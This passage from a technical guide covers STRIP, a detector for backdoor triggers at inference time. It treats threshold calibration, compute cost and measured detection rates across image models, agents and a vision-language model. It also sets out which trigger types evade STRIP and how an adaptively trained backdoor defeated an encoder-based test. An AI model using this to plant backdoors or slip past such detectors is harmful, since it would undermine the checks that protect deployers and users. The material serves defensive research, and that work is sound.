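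The normal fit is most useful when the sample is small, because it uses every score and not just the lowest few. If the scores are normally distributed, a fitted 1% threshold is about as precise as one from ranking nearly four times as many inputs. With 200 inputs, fitting instead of ranking reduces the standard deviation of the true FRR from 0.70 to about 0.36 percentage points. If the scores are not normally distributed, the fit has an error that more data will not remove. A defender with a few hundred clean inputs can reasonably compute both thresholds and distrust the fit if the two are far apart. With thousands, ranking is the safer choice.

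### The conformal guarantee

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that turns any score into a test with a guaranteed error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the version that applies here. For a new input with entropy score H and n clean calibration scores H₁ to H_n, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : H_i \le H\}}{n+1}$$

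The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen FRR. If the new input is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands among the lowest α(n + 1) places is at most α. This bound holds for any model, any number of classes and any distribution of scores.

With 2,000 calibration scores and α = 1%, the rule flags an input that scores below the 20th lowest. This is the STRIP-ViTA rule except in how it treats ties, so a defender who ranks the scores already has the guarantee in practice. Ties matter for the label-only scores, many of which are exactly zero. If 4% of calibration inputs score zero, the conformal rule gives any new input that scores zero a p-value of about 4% and passes it at α = 1%, while the STRIP-ViTA rule would flag it. The smallest possible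 p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% test needs at least 99 calibration inputs and a 0.1% test needs at least 999.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. Bates and colleagues observe that this may not satisfy someone who has only one, and they found in experiments that users with "unlucky" sets can have too many false alarms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the results for all test inputs depend on the same calibration set, so the excess false alarms don't average out over time.

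One remedy is a safety margin. Xian and colleagues apply conformal calibration to backdoor detection and bound the FRR by α with probability 1 − δ for the calibration set actually drawn. For STRIP, where low scores are the suspicious ones, their rule amounts to setting the threshold at the quantile

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the clean scores. With their default of 1,000 clean inputs and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A defender who wants an FRR of at most 5% would use the 7th lowest score. For an FRR of at most 1%, the margin is larger than the target, and the rule falls back on the single most extreme clean score. It would take about 18,400 clean inputs to do better. The margin is so wide because it covers all possible FRRs at once. A defender who needs only one can use the last column of the table above, which allows the 5th lowest of 1,000.

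### What the guarantee assumes

Both results require future clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. This assumption fails if the calibration inputs are all sharp daytime photographs but the camera also works at night. A less obvious failure is a change in the mix of classes, which can shift the FRR because the 1% is an average across classes. Suppose STRIP flags 6% of clean inputs in one class and 0.44% in the rest. If that class makes up a tenth of the traffic, the overall FRR is 1%. If its share grows to three tenths, the overall FRR rises to 2.1%, even though the rate within each class is unchanged.

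A subtler mismatch arises if the defender draws the overlays from the same images that are being scored. Eventually an image is blended with itself, which leaves it unchanged, so the model classifies it confidently. This lowers the calibration score in a way that never happens to new inputs. The defender can avoid this by splitting the held-out set into a pool of overlays and a separate calibration set.

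Some operators will want to limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs, called the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, limits that share on average when used with conformal p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share under the same assumption about clean inputs. However, the procedure can miss triggers when they are rare. With 2,000 calibration scores, 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, it has to flag at least 50 inputs or none, because no p-value can be small enough to flag fewer, so a single triggered input in a day's traffic would pass.

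Combining the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any triggered inputs is also risky. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a common way to do this, assumes independent p-values. With a large calibration set and three times as many test inputs, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

### What the libraries set

BackdoorBench's documentation describes a version of STRIP that records the smallest and largest entropy among the clean samples and flags inputs that exceed these thresholds, which presumably means inputs outside the range. The user therefore doesn't choose the FRR, which depends on the number of clean samples, n. It averages 2/(n + 1), or about 2% with 100 samples and 0.1% with 2,000. Adding clean samples tends to widen the range, so the detector flags fewer inputs, and a single clean sample with entropy near zero can make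 the lower threshold useless. The upper threshold causes half of the false alarms on average, although nothing in STRIP's reasoning suggests that an input-agnostic trigger would produce high entropy.

The example in BackdoorMBTI's tutorial compares the entropy with a pre-defined threshold. The false rejection rate (FRR) is unknown unless the user computes that threshold from the entropy of clean inputs on the deployed model.

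The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a parameter called false_acceptance_rate, with a default of 0.01. If the validation data are clean, this parameter can control only the FRR, because mitigate(), the method that prepares the defence, receives no other data. The toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* page nevertheless describes the parameter as "the percentage of acceptable false acceptance", which, taken literally, would be the FAR.

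The parameter's name can lead users to adjust it in the wrong direction. Lowering the value from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the threshold, so STRIP flags fewer inputs and may miss more attacks. A user who wants to miss fewer attacks should raise the value instead. To confirm this on an installed version, they can calibrate on one clean batch with the parameter at 0.05 and check that STRIP flags roughly 5% of another clean batch.

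The toolbox abstains on a rejected input by returning a row of zeros in place of class probabilities. A program that only looks for the largest entry will usually pick the first class and so count the rejected input as an ordinary prediction.

The tables in the supplement to *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* use "FRR" for what the STRIP papers call the FAR, and the other way round. The swap can be inferred because the share of triggered inputs that a detector rejects always equals one minus the "FRR", up to rounding.

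### Recalibrating after a change

A threshold is specific to one combination of model, preprocessing, blend weights, overlay pool and number of copies. Retraining, fine-tuning or compressing the model can shift the scores, and so can a new camera or a new group of users. After any such change, the defender can set a new threshold from clean data.

1. Fix the settings that affect the score, and store them with the model's version number.
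2. Collect new clean inputs from the current source and divide them into an overlay pool, a calibration set and a check set. Recent traffic is convenient but may contain triggers, so somebody has to vet it or collect the inputs under controlled conditions.
3. Score the calibration set, plot the scores and inspect the lowest ones by eye. An abnormal distribution can itself be a sign of a tampered model.
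4. Choose the FRR from the number of false alarms the operator can review, and take the corresponding rank. If exceeding that number would be costly, use the more cautious rank.
5. Run the detector on the check set. With a 1% threshold from 2,000 inputs and a check set of 1,000, about 10 alarms are expected, and anything from 3 to 18 is unremarkable. A count well outside that range suggests that the two sets differ or that the code treats them differently.
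6. In service, track the share of flagged inputs and the median score. Nearly all traffic is clean, so a lasting shift in the median usually means that the inputs or the model have changed.

When alarms increase, somebody has to examine the flagged inputs before changing the threshold. New lighting can cause an increase, but so can an attacker who has started using the trigger. In the second case, a program that automatically reset the threshold to restore the usual 1% alarm rate would lower it until most of the triggered inputs passed.

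## Choosing the number of copies and paying for them

Each perturbed copy requires one extra run of the model, so the number of copies, N, largely determines how much computation STRIP needs. More copies make the entropy score less noisy, but with diminishing returns.

### What more copies buy

An input's score depends partly on which overlays the program happens to draw. If the entropies of its individual copies have a standard deviation of s, the average over N copies has a standard deviation of s/√N, so halving the noise takes four times as many copies. Clean inputs also differ from one another in ways that extra copies don't remove, because some images dominate an overlay more than others. With τ for the standard deviation of those lasting differences, the standard deviation of clean scores is

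$$\sigma_N = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}}$$

It falls steeply at first and then levels off at τ.

The noise matters because the detection threshold sits in the lower tail of the clean scores. A wider spread lowers the threshold, leaving less room below it for triggered inputs. The table shows the effect for an illustrative detector modelled on the CIFAR-10 classifier with the small patch (mean 0.97 bits, standard deviation 0.30 at N = 100), assuming that s is 0.6 bits and that scores are normally distributed. The last column is for a hypothetical trigger that fails on one copy in ten, with an entropy of 1 bit on those copies and zero on the rest.

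| N | Standard deviation of clean scores | Threshold at 1% FRR | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.27 | practically none |

In this example, using only ten copies with the threshold set for 100 would raise the FRR from 1% to about 2.3%. Noise also helps an attacker who can resubmit a rejected input, because each attempt draws new overlays.

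### The rule for N

Gao and colleagues propose gradually raising the number of copies, N, until the standard deviation of the clean inputs' scores hardly changes. This needs no triggered inputs. They tried values from 2 to 100 on GTSRB and settled on 10. With about ten copies, every triggered traffic sign they tested scored below every clean one. Their main experiments used 100, though, and in the follow-up on text and audio they explain that they kept that number for consistency and that it may not be optimal.

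The rule has no numerical stopping point and doesn't account for the scores of triggered inputs. In the table above, going from 10 to 100 copies lowers the standard deviation by only 14%, but the share of missed triggers drops from a quarter to almost nothing. The GTSRB trigger had an ASR of 100%, which may be why ten copies were enough. A less reliable trigger could need more, and there is no way to tell from clean data, so it makes sense to use somewhat more copies than the number at which the curve flattens if the added computation is acceptable.

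Plotting the threshold against N is also useful and takes only one calibration run. The defender scores each clean input with 100 copies, keeps the individual entropies, and averages the first 10, 20 or 50 of them. For 2,000 images that is 200,000 predictions, or about two minutes at the speed measured on GTSRB.

Researchers who test STRIP choose very different values of N, the number of clean samples used per input, so compute figures for STRIP are hard to interpret without N. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for forecasting models, uses 100 samples in its STRIP baseline, while *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses 15 when it runs STRIP on a language model.

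### The measured times

Gao and colleagues timed the GTSRB detector with ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. They ran it on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor (GPU) that Google Colab provided for free. Blending ten copies took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.025 ms, for a total of 6.125 ms. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 ms.

The paper describes STRIP as "1.32 times longer" than ordinary inference. This figure is the ratio of STRIP's overhead alone (6.125 ms) to the time for an ordinary prediction (4.63 ms). A system that first classifies the input and then tests it needs 10.755 ms, or 2.32 times the original time.

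Putting the input and its copies in one batch would be faster. Going from one image to ten added about 1.4 ms, or 0.155 ms per additional image, so a batch of eleven should take roughly 6.2 ms. Including blending, the total would be about 1.36 times the ordinary time. This assumes that the 4.63 ms is for one image processed alone.

The follow-up also reports running times for two text classifiers and one audio classifier. The text detector replaces words instead of blending images, and the audio detector adds two recordings together.

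| Task | N | Ordinary prediction (ms) | STRIP (ms) | STRIP divided by ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 10 | 4.63 | 6.125 | 1.32 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 20 | 11.77 | 49.33 | 4.19 |
| Consumer complaints | 20 | 83.56 | 117.8 | 1.41 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 1.58 | 2.56 | 1.62 |

Gao and colleagues report a ratio of 4.24 for film reviews, but their times work out to 4.19. They also don't say whether the STRIP times for text and audio include the ordinary prediction. If the times include it, the ratios in the last column are the total slowdown. Otherwise, running the prediction and STRIP in sequence takes 5.19, 2.41 and 2.62 times as long as the prediction alone.

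The low ratio for complaints is also weak evidence that the test is fast. STRIP takes longer than an ordinary prediction by a similar amount for both kinds of text, 34 ms for complaints and 38 ms for reviews. The ratio is lower for complaints because an ordinary prediction takes seven times as long for them as for reviews. The researchers don't explain this difference, and text length doesn't seem to account for it, since both classifiers are LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, and the complaints are only 50% longer than the reviews (150 words against 100).

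The error rates reported for text and audio come from tests with 100 copies, but the times were measured with only 10 or 20. The faster detectors may therefore not be as accurate as the ones in the results tables.

### Delay and total computation

On the K80, classifying ten images took only 1.3 times as long as classifying one, even though the model does ten times as much arithmetic. A GPU performs many calculations in parallel, and one small image leaves most of it idle, so the copies can use the spare capacity.

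Batching keeps this extra computation from slowing the server only while there is idle capacity. A busy server already fills its batches with inputs from different users, so every perturbed copy takes the place of another input. With ten copies per input, such a server handles about one eleventh of its former traffic, and with 100 copies about one hundredth. Gao and colleagues suggest running the copies on N separate replicas of the model, which shortens the delay further but requires more hardware.

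Customers of a paid prediction service usually can't benefit from idle capacity. If the service charges $1 per 1,000 images, a customer who submits a million images a month pays $1,000 without STRIP, $11,000 with ten copies per input and $101,000 with 100. Sending the copies together saves time but doesn't reduce a per-image charge. A rate limit can be just as restrictive, since testing one input with 100 copies takes about ten seconds at ten images per second.

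On a small device that can't process images in batches, each extra copy adds delay and uses more energy. If the GTSRB model classified images one at a time, at 4.63 ms each, an input and its ten copies would take 51 ms, and an input with 100 copies would take 468 ms. A camera whose processor needs 50 ms per image can normally handle 20 frames a second. With ten copies per frame it handles fewer than two frames a second, and with 100 copies it takes five seconds per frame.

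### STRIP beside newer detectors

The difference between delay and computation also affects published comparisons. *SCALE-UP* (2023) introduced a detector that brightens an image by several factors and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. The paper timed it against STRIP and other detectors on the same hardware, with all of an input's copies in one batch. SCALE-UP was faster than STRIP and only about 5% slower than ordinary prediction. But according to *BeniFul* (2024), a later defence paper, SCALE-UP needs 10 model runs per input, compared with 100 for STRIP and 80 for TeCo, a detector that compares how predictions hold up under different kinds of image corruption. The 5% therefore measures added delay, and someone who pays per prediction would pay for all 10 runs.

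*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) gives total times for 50,000 photographs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text:

| Detector | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 637 min 34 s | 765 ms |
| STRIP | 253 min 43 s | 304 ms |
| SCALE-UP | 9 min 7 s | 11 ms |
| BDetCLIP | 3 min 8 s | 3.8 ms |

That paper's detector, BDetCLIP, compares the image with two sets of class descriptions written in advance. It doesn't alter the image, but it works only on models that also process text.

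The number of model runs doesn't fully explain these times. TeCo took 2.5 times as long as STRIP, although *BeniFul* lists fewer runs for it. *BDetCLIP* attributes this to TeCo's slow image corruptions. STRIP took 28 times as long as SCALE-UP, although their listed runs differ only by a factor of ten. The settings may differ between the two papers, but how a detector prepares its copies can matter as much as how many it makes.

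*RAP* (2021) describes a detector for text that runs the model twice per input, compared with N + 1 times for STRIP. Setting up RAP requires modifying one of the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, so a defender who only receives predictions cannot use it.

### Stopping early

A defender can save many model runs without changing a single verdict. Entropy is never negative, so the running total for an input can only grow. STRIP flags an input if its N entropies add up to at most N times the threshold T. As soon as

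$$\sum_{n=1}^{m} H_n > N\,T$$

after m copies, the input is certain to pass, and the program can skip the rest.

For the CIFAR-10 model with the small patch, N is 100 and T is 0.28 at an FRR of 1%, so an input passes once its total entropy exceeds 28 bits. A clean input with the average entropy of 0.97 bits per copy passes after 29 copies. On GTSRB, where the threshold is 0.081 and the clean average is 0.53, it passes after 16. Clean inputs with unusually low entropy take longer. Stopping early avoids very few copies for flagged inputs, because with ten classes each remaining copy could add up to 3.32 bits. Even an input whose entropies are all zero can't be flagged with certainty until copy 92.

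Stopping early loses some of the speed of batching, because the program has to check the results before running more copies. Running the copies in groups of ten is a reasonable compromise, and the average CIFAR-10 input would then need three groups. Inputs that pass early also don't get a full score, which makes it harder to monitor the median score over time. And if outsiders can measure the response time, they can infer roughly how suspicious an input looked.

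A two-stage test saves more computation but can change verdicts. The defender scores every input with ten copies and makes the other 90 only if the first score is in the lowest 10% of clean-input scores. Clean inputs then need 19 copies on average. For the illustrative detector and unreliable trigger above, the first stage would wrongly clear about one triggered input in 7,000, while a single test with 20 copies misses 4%. The second stage keeps the 100-copy threshold, so the FRR can't exceed the original 1%. The defender loses protection against triggers that fail often enough to look harmless in the first ten copies.

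### Testing only some inputs

Some newer defences run a quick check on everything and a full audit only where the quick check finds something odd. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. An ordinary step takes 0.65 seconds, and the quick check adds 0.034. The full audit adds another 0.79 seconds, but in the timed runs only about 3% of clean steps needed it, so the overhead on clean steps was 9–10%. Auditing every step would have raised the time per step to 1.40 seconds. TeCo took 12.9 to 15.4 seconds on the same agents.

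The lightweight check sent 98–100% of triggered steps on to the audit. It measures how unusual the model's internal state is, so it needs access that STRIP does not. Any triggered step that looks normal at this point skips the audit. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot-control models, similarly runs a monitor all the time and a more computationally intensive search for the trigger after an alarm. Such a screen saves more time when the full test is slower. In *Isolate Trigger* (2025), the screen takes 0.14 to 0.53 seconds per sample and the full test takes 2.5 to 541 seconds.

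A defender without access to the model's internals can use the predicted class to decide which inputs to test. If a face-recognition system opens a door only for certain people, STRIP needs to run only when the model predicts one of them. If that happens for 5% of inputs, testing takes 95% less computation, and an attacker who wants the door to open still has to pass the test. The defender loses protection against triggers that target other classes, and should set the threshold using clean inputs that the model assigns to the tested classes.

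Testing a random 10% of inputs takes a tenth of the computation but misses nine out of ten attacks, even with a perfect detector. Sampling is more useful for discovering that a model has a backdoor. If the attacker uses the trigger 22 times, the chance of testing at least one of those inputs is 90%. Another option is to answer immediately and run STRIP later, when hardware is idle. Users then notice no delay, but the test can no longer block an attack, which may be acceptable for a model that sorts complaints but not for one that steers a car.

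Running only the first part of the model also takes less computation. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP to controllers that plan their actions with a learned simulator, and compared the planned actions across eight blends instead of computing entropy. Each test required nine full planning passes, which they consider impractical for real-time control. Comparing the outputs of the encoder, which first processes the image, took a fraction of the time and separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly for the two triggers they report. However, this test requires access to the model's internals, and an attacker can train a backdoor to evade it. When Riaño and colleagues did so, the test's AUC, the chance that a triggered input looks more suspicious than a clean one, fell from 1.00 to 0.49, no better than guessing.

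## How well STRIP detects image triggers

In the 2019 experiments, STRIP caught almost every triggered image while flagging about 1% of clean ones. Other researchers, who have since run it as a baseline for their own detectors, have mostly confirmed that it can detect small, solid patches, though less reliably than in 2019. In their tests, it did no better than guessing on several other kinds of trigger.

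### The original experiments

Gao and colleagues trained five backdoored models: two on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. For each model, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, blending each image with 100 others from the same dataset. The triggered images were used only to measure the false acceptance rate. The MNIST triggers were the nine-pixel square and a heart as large as the whole image, and the colour images carried a small or a large patch. The attack success rate was 100% for every model except the one with the MNIST square.

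| Model and trigger | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| MNIST, heart | – | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large patch | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small patch | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%, but their table lists a FAR of 1.85% for the square trigger on MNIST, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits. Getting the FAR below 1% for that model requires an FRR of about 3%. In comparing STRIP with other detectors, they report an average FAR of 0.46%, which is the mean of 1.85% and three zeros.

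Failed triggers can't explain the 37 misses, because at an ASR of 99.86% only about three of 2,000 triggered digits should fail to reach the target class. The low threshold is a likelier cause. At 0.026 bits, STRIP catches a triggered digit only if the entropies of its 100 blended copies total no more than 2.6 bits, so the digit escapes detection if the model splits its probability evenly between two classes on just three copies. The threshold for the CIFAR-10 model with the small patch allows a total of 28 bits, and the highest score among its triggered images was far lower, at 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits.

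A FAR of 0% here means that STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered inputs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence). This bound applies only to new images shown to the same model, because each row of the table comes from a single model. The networks were also small, with 81,000 to 308,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 models classified only 87% of clean images correctly. A ResNet18, the kind of network that later papers often use, reaches about 95%.

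### Faint, large and multiple triggers

Gao and colleagues then tried to make detection harder on CIFAR-10, first by making the small patch 50% to 90% transparent. At 90%, a person can barely see the patch, but the ASR was still 99.93%. With the FRR set to 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered images at 90% transparency and none at the other four levels. However, the clean and triggered scores started to overlap. At 90% transparency, one triggered image scored 0.62 bits, above the threshold of 0.22.

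STRIP also detected a large trigger, a 70% transparent picture of Hello Kitty that covered the entire image. The trigger had an ASR of 99.98%, and every triggered image had lower entropy than every clean one. The gap was narrow, from 0.0024 to 0.0035 bits, but a threshold that rejects even a few clean images would normally lie well above it and so catch every triggered image. Large triggers like this one reportedly evade Neural Cleanse.

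The next two models had ten triggers each, shaped like the digits 0 to 9. In one model, each trigger led to a different class. The worst result was a FAR of 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%, for the trigger that made the model classify images as airplanes. In the other model, all ten triggers led to the same class, and STRIP separated clean and triggered images perfectly. These results are unsurprising, since STRIP examines one input at a time and the model's other triggers are not part of that test. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that stands out from the rest, so it works less well when many classes have a backdoor.

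Only a less accurate classifier clearly weakened STRIP. Gao and colleagues used the large patch to backdoor a shallow network with two convolutional layers, which classified only about 70% of clean images correctly. The FAR was 0.45% at an FRR of 2%, 0.6% at 1% and 0.9% at 0.5%, whereas the eight-layer network had no misses at any of these settings. They conclude that detection improves as networks get deeper and more accurate. Two networks are weak evidence for that, especially as the ASR also differed slightly (about 99% against 100%). They also found that most of the missed images were no longer classified as the target class, so the share of successful attacks that STRIP missed was even smaller than the FAR.

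These tests all used input-agnostic triggers. A source-specific trigger, which a later section covers, gave a different result.

### Overlays from an unrelated dataset

The overlays don't have to resemble the images under test. In the STRIP-ViTA paper, Gao and colleagues overlaid traffic signs on CIFAR-10 photographs and vice versa. The attack success rate was 100% on both ResNet20 classifiers, and the false acceptance rate was 0% at every false rejection rate from 0% to 2%.

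The traffic-sign model appears to be the one from the first paper, since it has the same clean accuracy and ASR. Its threshold for a 1% FRR was 0.083 bits with photographs as overlays, compared with 0.081 with other traffic signs. The two papers calculated their thresholds differently, but the photographs evidently made the model's predictions on clean signs about as uncertain as other signs did. A defender with few clean images can therefore take the overlays from a public dataset and keep their own images for setting the threshold.

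Gao and colleagues also tested ResNet44, a deeper network, and STRIP again missed no triggered images. The FAR in these tests fits their description of STRIP as insensitive to model complexity, but the threshold did depend on the model. On traffic signs, the 1% threshold fell from 0.083 bits with ResNet20 to 0.034 with ResNet44, because the deeper model gave more confident predictions on the blended clean images at the low end of the entropy range. Triggered images still scored below the threshold, but images with an imperfect trigger could more easily have scored above it and been missed.

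### A model that somebody else backdoored

Gao and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, but for one test they downloaded a backdoored LeNet, a small convolutional network, that the Neural Cleanse researchers had published. Its trigger is a white two-by-two-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. The model classified 96.51% of clean images correctly and had an ASR of 97.44%. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at an FRR of 3% and 5.95% at an FRR of 5%.

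Part of that FAR is harmless. The trigger failed on 2.56% of images, and a triggered image that the model still classifies correctly can easily score like a clean one. Even if STRIP let all of these through, they would account for only about a third of the misses at an FRR of 3%. So between 4.7% and 7.3% of all triggered images passed STRIP and were classified as the target class. The trigger worked on those images but presumably failed on many of their blended copies.

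Raising the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean images wrongly flagged, from 3% to 5% reduced the number of triggered images that STRIP missed by less than a fifth. This suggests that most of the missed images had entropy well inside the clean range.

Gao and colleagues take the result as support for their view that stronger attacks are easier to detect. They argue that an attacker who deliberately lowers the ASR gives up much of the reason for planting a backdoor and might as well use a universal adversarial patch, which needs no access to the training data. That is a fair point about a backdoor that works half the time, but this one worked on 97 images out of 100, which most attackers would consider reliable, and STRIP's FAR still rose from zero to several percent. The LeNet also differs from the other models in trigger size and architecture, so it is unclear how much of the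 change is due to the lower ASR. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same tendency, with clean and triggered scores separating clearly when the ASR is high and overlapping when it is low.

### Later tests by other researchers

Papers that propose a new detector often compare it with STRIP. Many report STRIP's AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC mentioned earlier. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value below that means triggered inputs tend to have higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on.

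*IBD-PSC* (2024), which introduces a detector that scales a model's internal parameters, tested STRIP on ResNet18 with the official code and default settings. It used CIFAR-10 and SubImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. *NCCR* (2025) used ResNet-34. Its results table doesn't name the metric, but higher values are evidently better. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used PreActResNet18 and made sure the ASR was above 90%. It screened training images instead of inputs to a deployed model, and its version of CIFAR-10 had one class with twice as many images as each of the others. The last column gives the share of triggered images that STRIP caught in the *RPP* tests, followed by the share of clean images it flagged.

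| Attack and type of trigger | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (unnamed metric) | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | ResNet18, SubImageNet-200 (AUROC) | PreActResNet18, imbalanced CIFAR-10 (caught / false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.840 | 90.2% / 18.9% |
| PhysicalBA: patch made for physical use | – | 0.884 | 0.618 | – |
| Blend: faint picture over the whole image | 0.742 | 0.453 | 0.799 | 77.8% / 26.3% |
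| SIG: faint wave pattern | 0.645 | – | – | 88.6% / 30.7% |
| ReFool: reflection of another picture | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| IAD: different pattern for each image | – | 0.962 | 0.528 | – |
| ISSBA: invisible, different for each image | – | 0.364 | 0.768 | 40.2% / 22.8% |
| WaNet: slight warping | – | 0.469 | 0.563 | 10.5% / 33.2% |
| BATT: rotation | – | 0.449 | 0.554 | – |

STRIP does best on the patch in three of the four columns and second best on it in the fourth. On warping and rotation, its results are close to guessing or worse, and a later section explains why. In tests by Lin and colleagues on WaNet, STRIP flagged clean images three times as often as triggered ones.

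A high ASR doesn't guarantee detection. In a separate analysis using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, *IBD-PSC* reports that STRIP's AUROC is 0.931 for BadNets but 0.469 for WaNet and 0.449 for BATT, although all three attacks have an ASR above 99%. Stronger attacks may be easier to detect when they use the same type of trigger, but this doesn't hold across different types.

STRIP's performance also depends on the dataset. IAD is the easiest attack for it to detect on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on SubImageNet-200, while its scores on ISSBA and Blend rise from below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 to almost 0.8 on SubImageNet-200. *NCCR* found much smaller differences between datasets, with scores on GTSRB slightly below those on CIFAR-10 for all four of its attacks. A description such as "fails on Blend" is therefore of little use without the dataset and model.

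Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that are absent from the table. STRIP caught none of the Narcissus images, 17.6% of those from Sleeper Agent and 20.7% of those from an attack listed as Trojan. The Trojan result is odd because this is presumably the attack from which the original STRIP experiments took their colour patches, and STRIP missed none of the images with those patches.

When Lin and colleagues gave one class 100 times as many images as each of the others, STRIP's detection rate for BadNets fell from 90.2% to 49.5%, and it flagged 22.4% of clean images. They attribute such declines to global thresholds and other statistics that the largest class dominates. The overlays may also contribute, because if they come from the same data, about 92% of them show the largest class. A clean image of that class is then nearly always blended with another image of the same class, which lowers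 its prediction entropy.

Two 2026 papers on other kinds of model also found that STRIP detects patches better than other triggers. Kou and colleagues ran STRIP on the screenshots that computer-operating agents receive, with a threshold set to flag 1% of clean steps. It caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% for any other type. Riaño and colleagues tested controllers that plan with a learned simulator. They report an AUROC of 1.00 for a patch and 0.72 for an additive trigger, which blending largely removed before it could affect the planned action.

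### Why the same attack gets different results

Reported results for STRIP against the Blend attack differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues perfectly detected the Hello Kitty trigger from the 2017 paper that introduced the attack, while *IBD-PSC* reports an AUROC of 0.453 for STRIP.

The blend weight is one possible reason. A trigger picture blended into the input at 30% strength falls to 15% if STRIP averages the input with the overlay, but stays at 30% if STRIP adds the two at full weight and the sum isn't clipped. An opaque patch is still obvious at half strength, so the two blending methods could easily disagree on a faint trigger but agree on a solid patch.

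Attacks that share a name also differ in their settings. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) complain in *TrojanZoo* that researchers evaluate attacks and defences under inconsistent settings, which makes their conclusions impossible to compare. In their own measurements, a BadNets patch of three by three pixels had an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 when opaque and 72.4% when 80% transparent. On a ten-class selection from ImageNet, a patch of seven by seven pixels with the same transparency had an ASR of only 11.4%.

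These differences affect detection rates. If an attack's success rate is 72.4%, STRIP could miss more than a quarter of triggered images without letting a successful attack through. Some researchers exclude failed triggers from detection rates, while others include them. Kou and colleagues use both methods in one paper. Their main comparison counts only the triggered steps on which the agent did what the attacker wanted, but their comparison with STRIP counts all triggered steps. They warn readers not to compare the two sets of results.

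Papers that use the name STRIP differ in how many copies they make and how they score them. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), on networks that process signals over time, blends each input with 100 samples from a pool of 200 and measures entropy in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Using nats instead of bits doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does change thresholds, since 0.28 bits is 0.19 nats. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes eight copies, at a weight of 0.5. Its models answer in sentences, so it replaces entropy with a measure of how much the answers' wording varies. A second version counts how many answers contain the attacker's target, which a real defender wouldn't know.

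Thresholds are the last major difference. The share of clean images flagged should stay near the chosen FRR whatever the attack, but in the mildly imbalanced tests by Lin and colleagues it ranged from 0.8% for Narcissus to 33.2% for WaNet. They used official implementations and recommended settings where available, but such a wide spread suggests the threshold didn't fit each model's clean scores. This makes their detection rates hard to compare with the original ones, which were measured at an FRR of 1%.

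### How to judge a reported baseline

The result for an opaque patch with an ASR near 100% is a good first check, because STRIP should catch nearly all such inputs at a low FRR. If it doesn't, the blending, the score or the threshold may be unsuitable for that model, and the same problem could affect the results for subtler triggers. By this standard, the AUROC of 0.931 for BadNets in *IBD-PSC* is a little low, and the 0.840 on SubImageNet-200 is low enough to suggest a problem. These numbers may still accurately show how the default settings perform on a larger network, which is useful to anyone who plans to use those defaults.

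A defender also can't work out from the AUROC alone how many attacks will get through. If the clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.931 means that STRIP catches about 41% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 1%. If most triggered inputs instead score zero and the rest score exactly like clean ones, the same AUROC means that STRIP catches about 86% at that FRR. The second case is closer to how STRIP should work, but a defender needs the detection rate at a stated FRR to know how many attacks STRIP misses.

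The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, is even easier to misread. A detector that flags every input gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the inputs are triggered. *IBD-PSC* reports an AUROC of 0.364 for STRIP against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, which means STRIP tended to rate clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones, yet its F1 of 0.526 could be mistaken for partial success.

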